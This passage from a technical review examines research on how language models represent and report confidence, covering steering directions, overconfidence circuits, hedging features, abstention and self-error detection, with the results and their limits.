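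Miao and Ungar call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the network treats the effort of solving a problem as a sign of confidence. However, their combined prompt has the model give its rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so written reasoning cannot have caused the reversal. It may have come from the network preparing to solve the problem, or just from the different wording of the prompt.

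It is also unclear whether the model gave higher ratings to problems it was likely to fail. A negative cosine between two directions does not establish this, and testing it would require the correlation between ratings and accuracy under each prompt.

### Setting the rating from outside

The direction for stated confidence affects the ratings. Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 different notes about how confident the model should be, then compared activations from high and low ratings of the same question so that its subject and difficulty cancelled out. The table shows the average rating on competition mathematics problems when they steered the base models along this direction.

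| Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% |

A direction built from mathematics problems also moved ratings on trivia and exam questions, though much less in Qwen than in the other two models. Average ratings without steering sometimes differed between experiments. For Llama on the exam questions, the average was 48.5% in one table and 18.7% in another. Whether steering raised or lowered ratings is therefore more certain than by how much.

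Directions from the base models also shifted ratings in the assistants built from them. The assistant version of Llama gave an average rating of 87.8% by default, 11.4% when steered down and 95.8% when steered up. So post-training left much of the base model's mechanism for setting ratings in place. This is compatible with preference training pushing ratings up, but the experiment doesn't isolate preference training from the rest of post-training.

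Miao and Ungar then used their accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer on each question. The probe estimated the model's chance of being right, and they adjusted this estimate with a correction fitted to other questions. They then applied the steering strength that usually produced a matching confidence rating. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

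The resulting rating is close to the probe's estimate by design, so a developer could get much the same benefit by showing users the estimate itself. The experiment shows that the ratings can convey this information when outside software supplies it, but not why the network does not do this on its own.

### Parts of the network that raise ratings on wrong answers

Steering along one direction can change a rating, but it doesn't show which parts of the network normally set that rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts that raise ratings when an answer is wrong. They used two assistants with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

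From the model's next-token scores just before it wrote a rating, Zhao and colleagues took the average for six high ratings, from 70 to 99, and subtracted the average for six low ones, from 0 to 30:

$$L = \text{average score(high ratings)} - \text{average score(low ratings)}$$

A positive *L* means that the model leans towards a high rating. For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation, identical except that the model gave the true answer. In some cases *L* was much lower in the second version, so the model leaned towards a lower rating for the truth than for its own mistake. The researchers used only these cases in their search.

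The search covered attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the activations at a single token. For each connection between components, the researchers measured how much the signal changed when the true answer replaced the wrong one. They multiplied this change by the gradient, which measures how strongly *L* responds to that signal. They averaged the gradient over five steps between the two versions because its value at a single point can be misleading.

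Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of *L* on the wrong answers. The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers and were much the same for different sets of questions. In Qwen, eight of the top ten components for PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, were also in the top ten for each of the two other datasets.

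Zhao and colleagues describe this circuit as driving inflated confidence. It seems to favour the model's own answer over any replacement, true or false, and doesn't appear to detect wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the model's answer with a different wrong answer, confidence fell by about as much as when they substituted the true one.

A model may rate its own mistakes highly because it evaluates an answer using the same faulty knowledge that produced it, even when the evaluation is a separate step. For example, a strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago may lead the model to name Chicago as his birthplace and then to judge that answer a good fit for the question.

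This explanation is limited by the selection of cases. When Zhao and colleagues searched the cases in which the true answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit, with none of the same components in its top ten. So these networks also contain parts that tend to give true answers higher ratings, at least on some questions. The researchers describe the original circuit as one part of a wider system for estimating confidence.

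In Qwen, Zhao and colleagues also compared the circuit that produces the confidence rating with the one that produces the factual answer. The two circuits shared only about three of their top ten components. Zhao and colleagues argue that the mechanism for producing the rating is poorly matched to the one for recalling facts. As with perpendicular directions, though, different components can still receive related information.

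### Ratings that ignore the answer

The circuit's limited sensitivity to truth fits other evidence that confidence ratings depend little on the answer being rated. According to Miao and Ungar, *ADVICE*, a 2026 paper by Seo, Lim and Kim, uses attention and gradients to identify this "answer-independence" as a driver of overconfidence, and proposes further training to correct it. This explanation predicts behaviour like that of Claude Sonnet 4, which gave filled-in answers an average rating of 95.7% when about half of them were false.

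This can be reconciled with the experiments on Gemma, where overwriting the answer sent ratings to the bottom of the scale. That intervention left the network with no recognisable answer, and a rating could depend heavily on whether there is a plausible answer but much less on which one it is. Swapping Dodoma for Dar es Salaam would then change the rating only a little, far less than replacing either city with noise.

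The models also differ. Gemma favoured the high end of its scale but also used the low end, and its ratings were informative. The smaller models in Zhao and colleagues' study were initially far worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.49 to 0.57 on PopQA against Gemma's 0.12 on trivia. Some of that gap reflects PopQA's harder questions and the smaller models' lower accuracy.

### Whether the repaired ratings still distinguish answers

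Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of improving the ratings by changing the outputs of the top ten components. In mean ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average output when the true answer was in place. In steering, they subtracted a fraction of the average difference between the component's outputs with the wrong answer and with the true answer. They made these changes only at the rating step, so the answers stayed the same. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, with a constant rating for comparison.

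| Repair | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, half strength | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, 0.6 strength | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, 0.8 strength | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| A constant 20%, if 20% of answers are right | 0 | 0.160 |

Mean ablation appears to solve the problem, since it reduces ECE by 97%. But as in the 20-question example, a constant rating can also have an ECE of zero. If a share *a* of the answers is right and the model rates each one *a*, then

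$$\text{Brier} = a(1-a)^2 + (1-a)a^2 = a(1-a)$$

The score of 0.161 after mean ablation is the same as a model would get by rating every answer 20.2% and being right 20.2% of the time. Llama was right on roughly a fifth of these questions. Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results do not show whether the repaired ratings still separate right answers from wrong ones. Mean ablation may mostly have shifted the model's ratings to about 20%.

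Steering at half strength almost certainly produced ratings that separated correct from incorrect answers better than mean ablation did, because it had a lower Brier score at the same accuracy, despite a larger expected calibration error (ECE). A reader who compared only the ECEs would choose mean ablation, the repair that discarded more information about which answers were correct.

The repairs helped less on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen's best Brier score after steering was 0.263, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by rating every answer 50%.

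The researchers also compared their repairs with Platt scaling, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its ratings using a logistic formula with two constants fitted to past results. Platt scaling had a lower ECE than either repair in all four comparisons. Zhao and colleagues do not claim to outperform such corrections, and present the repairs mainly as evidence that the components help to set the ratings. The repairs are good evidence that the components affect the level of the ratings, but much weaker evidence about how the network comes to rate some answers higher than others.

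Ratings depend partly on knowledge in some of these models. Gemma, for example, assesses its answer before it is prompted for a rating, and the resulting rating carries some information about correctness. But the assessment can share the mistakes that produced the answer, and components that respond only weakly to whether the answer is true can raise the rating. A model with both problems will give high ratings to most of its errors, even if a probe can distinguish some of those errors from correct answers.

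### A direction for doubtful wording

The experiments on Gemma provide little evidence about hedges because its answers were only a few words long and the researchers checked that none contained a hedge. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied wording directly in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They used a prompt designed to bring out uncertainty, and had another language model score how much doubt each answer expressed. They then took the questions with the most and the least doubtful answers, and compared the network's activations at the last token of the question:

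$$r = \text{average activations (doubtful)} - \text{average activations (assertive)}$$

They scaled this direction to a length of 1. Adding it to the activations while the model wrote made the answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The effect appeared in all three models but was weakest in Qwen2.5 7B. A direction taken from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other datasets.

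Because the direction comes from the end of the question, the network apparently begins to set the tone before it writes any of the answer. In the Gemma experiments, however, changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on the ratings. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the contrast suggests that a model may set how doubtful it sounds earlier than it sets a rating.

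Ji and colleagues also measured how closely the wording followed the model's own uncertainty, which they estimated with semantic entropy. Each cell in the table gives the correlation between doubtful wording and semantic entropy, then the share of questions the model refused to answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the wording tracked the spread of sampled answers perfectly.

| Model | Trivia | Google search questions | PopQA |
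|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 / 5.4% | 0.38 / 9.1% | 0.05 / 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 / 1.9% | 0.24 / 6.1% | 0.15 / 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 / 3.5% | 0.31 / 8.0% | 0.08 / 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 / 0.9% | 0.49 / 3.5% | 0.59 / 14.0% |

The wording was related to the model's uncertainty on trivia questions, but hardly at all on PopQA for the smaller models. Refusals probably make this mismatch look worse than it is. If a model replies "I don't know" every time, its wording expresses strong doubt, but its semantic entropy is low because the replies all mean the same thing. The two measurements then disagree even though the model has responded sensibly.

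Refusals cannot fully explain the differences in correlation, however. Mistral refused about as many PopQA questions as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but its correlation was 0.15, compared with 0.59 for Llama. The larger Llama had a higher correlation than the smaller one on all three datasets, so its wording seems to follow its uncertainty more closely.

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to align wording with semantic entropy. When the software detected a likely hallucination, it steered the answer towards more uncertain wording by an amount that depended on the gap between the two measures. The figures below are averages for Llama 3.1 8B over the three datasets.

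| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and assertive | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Wrong but hedged | almost none | 3.4% |
| Right | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Assertive errors fell by about 10 percentage points, and correct answers fell by 2 points. Only about a third of the removed errors became hedged answers, and the rest became refusals. The models also rarely hedged without refusing in their ordinary output. In these models, then, the direction mostly controls whether they answer, and only partly controls their use of phrases such as "I think".

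Some of the improvement came from disturbing the network, regardless of direction. As a control, the researchers steered in random directions at the same strength. On the Google search questions, assertive errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random steering and to 26.2% with the chosen direction. On trivia, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random steering and to 19.0% with the chosen direction. The chosen direction clearly outperformed random steering on the search questions and PopQA, but only slightly on trivia.

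### Certainty as the default

A direction that controls how doubtful an answer sounds may not explain why a model normally sounds certain. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) offers an explanation based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off.

The study used 450 short logic stories, 150 with a definite answer and 300 without one. In the first kind, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and the story rules out red and white, so the pencil is certainly in the blue box. In the second kind, the story rules out only white, so the pencil might be in the blue box.

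The model expressed its certainty in three formats. It could complete a sentence about the pencil with a word such as "is" or "might", answer the question or say "I don't know", or give a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Any rating below 5 counted as uncertain. The model consistently expressed certainty in the stories with a definite answer, so nearly all its errors were assertive answers to the 300 stories without one.

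To find the cause, the researchers used transcoders. A transcoder stands in for an MLP block and represents its computation as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that were more active in one kind of story than the other and that pushed the next word towards "is" or "might".

The certain and uncertain stories mostly activated the same features. Features specific to the certain stories contributed almost nothing to the model's choice of "is", while a small group specific to the uncertain stories contributed most of the push towards "might". When the researchers suppressed the 20 strongest uncertainty features, correct hedging on the uncertain stories fell from 99% to zero. When they suppressed the 20 strongest certainty features, the model still answered the certain stories with certainty every time. Suppressing random features had no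 effect in either case.

Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default, and that assertive errors occur when the uncertainty features are too weak to override it. They tested this by increasing the activity of the 20 uncertainty features on the model's errors. Raising it to 1.5 times the normal level turned 23 of the 34 wording errors into hedges, and raising it to 2.5 times turned 32 of them into hedges.

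The same features had much less effect on the other formats. The AUROC values in the table are calculated from the paper's error counts, with each response counted as either certain or uncertain and no errors assumed on the stories with a definite answer. They measure how well the responses separate the two kinds of story.

| Format | Errors on 300 uncertain stories | AUROC | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
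| Wording | 34 | 0.94 | 32 |
| Abstention | 82 | 0.86 | 30 |
| Rating | 241 | 0.60 | 1 |

(The paper gives the error rate for wording as 14%, but the 34 errors it analyses are 11% of the stories.)

The missing evidence therefore influenced the model's wording most of the time but had little effect on its ratings. On the errors, the model gave the rating 5 an average probability of 95%, and boosting the uncertainty features barely reduced that probability.

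This comparison is somewhat uneven because the rating prompt asked for a number without having the model answer first, whereas the wording prompt began a sentence about the pencil for the model to complete. In Gemma, much of the information behind a rating came from the finished answer, and Qwen3-4B had no finished answer to assess. A fairer test would ask the model to write "It might be in the blue box" and then rate that statement.

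The researchers boosted the features only on stories where a hedge was the right response, so a high rate of successful corrections shows that the features produce hedges, but not that boosting them would improve wording in general use. The suppression test is better evidence that the model normally relies on these features. The features also worked in other languages and on a different task, where boosting them changed "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire". On that task, stronger boosts increased the effect for improbable events, but the effect levelled off immediately for probable ones, so the content of the question still influenced how much doubt the model expressed.

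In the logic stories, the prompt contains everything the model needs to recognise its uncertainty, because the story plainly leaves two boxes as possible answers. A question about the capital of Tanzania contains no sign that the model's knowledge is poor, so the override has to depend on information from inside the network. If that information is weak, or never reaches the uncertainty features, the model will fall back on a plain statement.

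Ji and colleagues' correlations suggest that a model's knowledge has some influence on its wording when it answers factual questions, particularly in the larger Llama model. The evidence favours a weak connection to knowledge, rather than none, for both wording and ratings. But the two connections differ, since adjusting 20 features could turn almost every "is" into "might" yet left 240 of 241 overconfident ratings at 5.

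## Whether models have access to their own likelihood of error

When a model states a wrong answer with certainty, one of three things may be true inside the network:

- The activations contain no sign of the error, so nothing could have prompted a hedge.
- They contain a sign that a researcher's probe can read, but it has no effect on what the model does.
- The sign affects what the model does, for example by making it decline to answer, but its ratings or wording report the sign badly.

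Training a model to report its certainty can help only if the model contains some sign that it is likely to be wrong. There is evidence for all three possibilities, and different ones can apply to different errors by the same model.

### Certain errors on familiar questions

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. They tested open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. They kept a question only if the model's most probable reply and five sampled replies were all correct. Then they asked the question again with a few extra sentences in front. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a test, and one of them needs only half marks to pass. With these sentences added, the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

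The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure they chose the cut-off *t* that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, by minimising

$$(\text{wrong answers with certainty above } t) + (\text{right answers with certainty below } t)$$

Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above the cut-off. Post-training made models more certain of their errors. When the prompt began with the child's request, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in its instruction-tuned version. The largest model, Gemma 2 27B, was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors, but it would also reject more right answers, many of which had low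 certainty.

These high-certainty errors recurred on the same questions under the two prompts more often than chance would predict. The researchers measured overlap as the number of questions in both sets of errors divided by the number in at least one. When certainty was measured by token probability, the overlap was 18% to 36%, depending on the model and dataset. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 3% to 13%.

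None of the three measures could have warned a user about these errors, because each describes how strongly the model favours an answer under the current prompt. Suppose a model gives Dodoma a probability of 90% when someone simply asks for the capital of Tanzania, and the child's request shifts that 90% to Dar es Salaam. Nine in ten sampled answers will then be Dar es Salaam, and the agreement score will be as high as it was for the right answer. Any measure of the same kind would also miss such errors. Asking the question again without the extra sentences would expose the error, since the model still answers the plain question correctly.

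The Alice and Bob prompt is not entirely neutral, because it encourages guessing and might lead a model to imitate a mediocre student. The child's request contains no such hint, but it also produced high-certainty errors.

A sign of error that is missing from the output probabilities may still be present in the activations. The probes in *HACK* detected errors that researchers had induced in much this way. The recall-driven errors that Cheang and colleagues studied are more likely to lack any sign, since even the best probe had trouble detecting them. On the long paths in the ant task, Villuri and colleagues' smallest model came closest to having no sign, though a different probe might have found one.

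### Whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can

If a model has private information about its errors, it should predict them better than a second model trained on the same record of right and wrong answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which exam questions they would get right themselves and which the other model would.

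When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Qwen knew more of the subject matter, scoring 83.5% on the exam against Llama's 78.3%, so it was better at spotting wrong answers. To remove this advantage, the researchers had the models predict from the questions alone. The two then did about equally well. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and the corresponding figure for Qwen was 78.2%.

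Those two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama got 78.3% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have done about as well. Both models could have scored near 78% without learning much from the questions.

In the same study, the researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, including its own. It predicted its own results better after this training (AUROC 0.867) than after training on only its own record (0.835). The predictor trained on all eight records also ranked Llama 3 70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own probability that its answer was right. This comparison favors Qwen, because Llama had no training for the task.

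Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting errors is a general skill that a model learns from past results, and that introspection contributes little. They also found that predictions were better when they used the full text of an answer instead of only the chosen option. A model's phrasing and working therefore contain some evidence about its errors, which another model can learn to use.

*Masked by Consensus* argues that such tests can hide private information, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In its experiments, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. The researchers therefore compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's activations, using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

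On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions for factual subjects. In the tests that included a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, AUROC improved by 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers, on two trivia datasets. There was no reliable gain in mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a signal that comes from retrieving a fact.

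The advantage was real but of little practical use, since the reported gains and percentages imply that a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, even at the best layer. The selection of questions also works against the outside probe, because if it has learned to predict Llama's success from signs of Gemma's own success, it will be wrong wherever the two models differ. This handicap can appear only if Gemma's activations contain information specific to Gemma, so the gap between the probes is still evidence of private information. However, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how useful that information would be on ordinary questions.

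Tests of other kinds of self-prediction have also given mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about how their own answers would change if the prompt changed. Each model also learned to judge claims about the other, and did so as well as the other judged claims about itself, so there was no sign of privileged access. The experiment did not test whether the answers were right. According to *Masked by Consensus*, an earlier study by Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, but mostly in simple settings.

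A model's confidence ratings can be useful even if the model has no private information about its likelihood of error. Most readers cannot judge how hard a question is for a language model, so a rating that reflected only difficulty would still help them. Tests of privileged access show where a prediction could come from, but researchers have to look at a model's decisions to find out whether it uses private information.

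### Declining to answer

A model can act on its uncertainty by abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this without special training. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose and corrected these probabilities with temperature scaling. In a separate pass, each model rated its confidence in its answer.

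The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers described the choice with a logistic formula, where *C* is the confidence recorded in the first round and *D* is the question's difficulty:

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)}}$$

The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in the exponent is zero, which gives an implicit threshold of

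$$C = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

For example, without the difficulty term, setting $\beta_0$ to 4 and $\beta_C$ to −10 gives a threshold of 0.4. The model would then abstain 88% of the time when its confidence in an answer is 0.2, and 12% of the time when it is 0.6.

Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as the alternatives the researchers considered, including the question's topic and how easily a search could find relevant text. They recorded confidence before abstention was an option, so the choice to abstain could not have influenced it. The ratings also improved predictions of abstention beyond what token probabilities alone allowed, even though the ratings were worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

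To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it slightly did, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the steering direction. Steering towards high confidence reduced abstention, and steering the other way increased it. They attribute most of the effect to probability shifting between the abstention option and the real answers, with little change in the abstention threshold.

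This is good evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is an estimate of whether the model is right. The researchers chose the 50 questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so their direction partly represents a preference for the abstention option. Adding it would change abstention almost by definition. The association with confidence from the first round does not have this problem, because the models had no option to abstain in that round.

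In a final round, the researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, and they report that the models used their confidence to follow this instruction. By contrast, the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested adjusted only partly to a stated penalty for errors.

### Detecting an error after the fact

A model may also recognise a mistake after it has written the answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer.

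Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Since 75.5% of its first answers were right, about 84% of the answers it rejected must have been wrong. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. Only about a third of the changed answers were right, so overall accuracy rose modestly, to 79.2%.

The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than wrong answers it had generated itself. Some difference is unavoidable, because a model's own errors are the wrong answers it rates most plausible.

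Kumaran and colleagues argue that token probabilities alone could not support such a check, because the software had always picked the most probable text and no other answer looked better by that measure. They propose that the network makes a second, partly independent assessment of the finished answer, much as a person may fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The argument about probabilities is too strong, because an answer can be the most probable one at 30% and still be more likely wrong than right. A low probability could therefore serve as a warning without any second assessment.

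Their measurements are better evidence. Gemma's token probabilities and confidence ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74 (0.5 is chance). Among the wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones Gemma would reject when it checked them later (0.48), but the confidence ratings did so fairly well (0.74). Some information must therefore influence both the rating and the later check without appearing in the token probabilities.

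A probe on Gemma's activations at the position just after its answer predicted which errors it would reject with an AUROC of at least 0.89, compared with about 0.72 for the best combination of its ratings and probabilities. The information was present before the prompt mentioned a check. In a separate test, overwriting the answer left Gemma almost unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at that one position recovered about three quarters of this ability.

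A probe on the same activations weakly predicted which mistakes Gemma could correct. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while ratings and probabilities did no better than chance.

The study's impressive figures measure how well a probe predicts Gemma's verdicts, not how well it detects errors. The comparison of errors included only wrong answers, and the probe separated the ones Gemma rejected from the ones it accepted. For the two thirds of errors that Gemma accepted, its internal assessment was also wrong.

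### Ratings as a readiness to commit

A signal that predicts a model's verdict better than it predicts the truth might also explain why confidence ratings are so uninformative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests this idea in two phases.

In the first phase, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence, with nothing in the prompt about abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees its answer again and makes a choice. It can commit, in which case a fictitious user receives the answer, or abstain, in which case the user receives "I don't know". Each rating can then serve as a prediction of two different outcomes, whether the answer was right and whether the model would later stand by it. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap:

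$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC for the decision} - \text{AUROC for correctness}$$

In the main tests, four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. The rating here is a choice among ten labelled classes. For comparison, Kumaran computed the same gap for the probability of the chosen option. The table gives medians over the eight model-dataset combinations, except in the first column of figures, which gives ranges. The last two columns show what each measure could still predict after he removed the part it shared with the other.

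| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Gap | Remaining part: correctness | Remaining part: decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The ratings predicted the model's own later decision considerably better than they predicted whether it was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

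A positive gap alone does not show that ratings measure anything other than the chance of being right. A model might report an accurate estimate of that chance as its rating and abstain whenever the estimate falls below some threshold. In the earlier 20-question example, suppose the model rated ten answers 0.9 and ten answers 0.4, matching its accuracy on each group, and abstained below 0.5. The ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. They would predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.77, because even a well-calibrated rating does not separate the one wrong answer rated 0.9 from the nine right ones. The gap would be 0.23, even though the ratings reflected only the model's chance of being right.

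Kumaran tries to rule this out by removing the evidence about correctness from the ratings. He fits a straight line that predicts the rating from the token probability *c*, and keeps only what the line fails to explain:

$$\text{remainder} = \text{rating} - (a + b \times c)$$

He argues that if ratings were just noisy estimates of the chance of being right, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither the decision nor correctness. It still predicted the decision in all eight combinations, but its link to correctness fell to chance, and in several combinations a higher remainder went with slightly lower accuracy. The token probabilities predicted both outcomes about as well as before after the ratings' part was removed from them.

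The test is less decisive than this suggests, because it assumes that the noise affects only the report. The model's internal estimate could itself be faulty, and the model could use it for both its rating and its decision. Subtracting the token probability from the rating would then leave mostly the estimate's error. That error would still predict the decision, because it helped push the estimate above or below the threshold, but it would not predict correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

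The results show that confidence ratings and decisions share a component unrelated to whether the answer is correct. This component could be a separate readiness to commit or a systematic error in the model's estimate of its chances of being right, and the results don't distinguish between the two. Either way, a rating predicts whether the model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is true.

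The activations are consistent with either reading. In Gemma 4, a probe placed just after the answer predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain, although the model had not yet received the prompt about abstaining. A probe for correctness at the same position reached 0.66. Before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the signal that predicts the decision develops as the model writes its answer.

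Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along the direction that separates high confidence ratings from low ones, after removing the part it shares with a similar direction for token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Information specific to the ratings can therefore influence whether the model abstains. Steering along a direction specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained, so the decision seems to draw on both kinds of information.

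The gap was just as large in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, with a median of +0.16 across 16 combinations of model and dataset. When a model writes out its reasoning, its token probabilities are a poor proxy for evidence about correctness. Kumaran therefore treats them as only a partial reference for these models, and the test with the remainder is weaker evidence.

These models act on some information about their errors. In every combination that Kumaran tested, they abstained more often when the answer was wrong, by 3 to 26 percentage points. But the information they use to decide whether to abstain is only weakly related to correctness, and so are their ratings. In the models that did not write out their reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did.

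### Teaching as a test of access

If the network has usable information about its errors but fails to report it, a little training might teach it to do so. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tested this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered experiment. Before training, the model's confidence ratings barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. On 1,000 test questions, 97.7% of the ratings were near the maximum, and their AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A probe in the middle layers reached 0.84, so the network did have information about its errors that the ratings left out.

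To set the targets, Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The target rating rose in steps from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all of them were. The paper calls this measure self-consistency, but it counts answers that match the key rather than one another, so a mistake repeated ten times has a target of 5%. The targets therefore gave the model information about the facts as well as about how consistent its own answers were.

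The preregistered version used only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn from false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. The table gives the results for this version and for a second attempt that used all 2,000 questions.

| Outcome on new trivia questions | Before training | Preregistered version | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
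| AUROC of the ratings | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
| Ratings near the maximum | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The preregistered attempt failed, and the rules called for stopping. But the failure isn't evidence about whether the model had access to its own likelihood of error, because the training contained almost no examples of low confidence. The model could do well by writing 95% every time, whatever information it had, and a person given the same examples would have learned to do the same.

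Cacioli then dropped the filter and, in a result he reports as exploratory, the ratings separated right from wrong answers better than the uncertainty in the model's first-token probabilities did (0.774 against 0.701). When he shuffled the targets among the questions and trained another copy, its ratings did no better than chance. The improvement therefore required targets that matched their questions, since learning the format of a rating was not enough to produce it.

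The repaired ratings were crude, with almost all of them either 5% or 95%. Answers rated 95% were right 77% of the time, and those rated 5% were right 22% of the time, so both ratings were about 17 points too extreme. Accuracy also fell by about 7.5 points. False answers in the training data probably weren't the cause, because accuracy had fallen just as far in the filtered version, where the training answers were right.

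On exam questions not used in training, the AUROC of the ratings rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 54% to 77%, which training on trivia does not easily explain. The reply format had also changed, and the copy with shuffled targets gave a readable answer to only 66 of the 498 questions. Cacioli calls the improvement suggestive and says it needs replication.

The successful version shows that a small model can produce informative ratings after brief training, so an inability to express low confidence did not cause the original failure. Training with Brier rewards supports the same conclusion in other models. It is less clear whether the model learned to use an internal sign that its recall had failed or learned which kinds of trivia question usually go with a rating of 5%. Xiao and colleagues' predictors learned something like the latter about models whose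 internals they could not access. One predictor trained on exam questions ranked answers to trivia questions as well as one trained on trivia, so success on a new subject would not prove introspection either.

Cacioli's shuffled targets cannot separate these possibilities, because shuffling destroys both kinds of information. The missing comparison is to train a different model on the same questions and targets. If that model predicted Gemma's errors just as well as Gemma did, Gemma would have learned patterns in its errors that another model can also learn. If Gemma did better, the training would have linked its ratings to something only its own activations contain.
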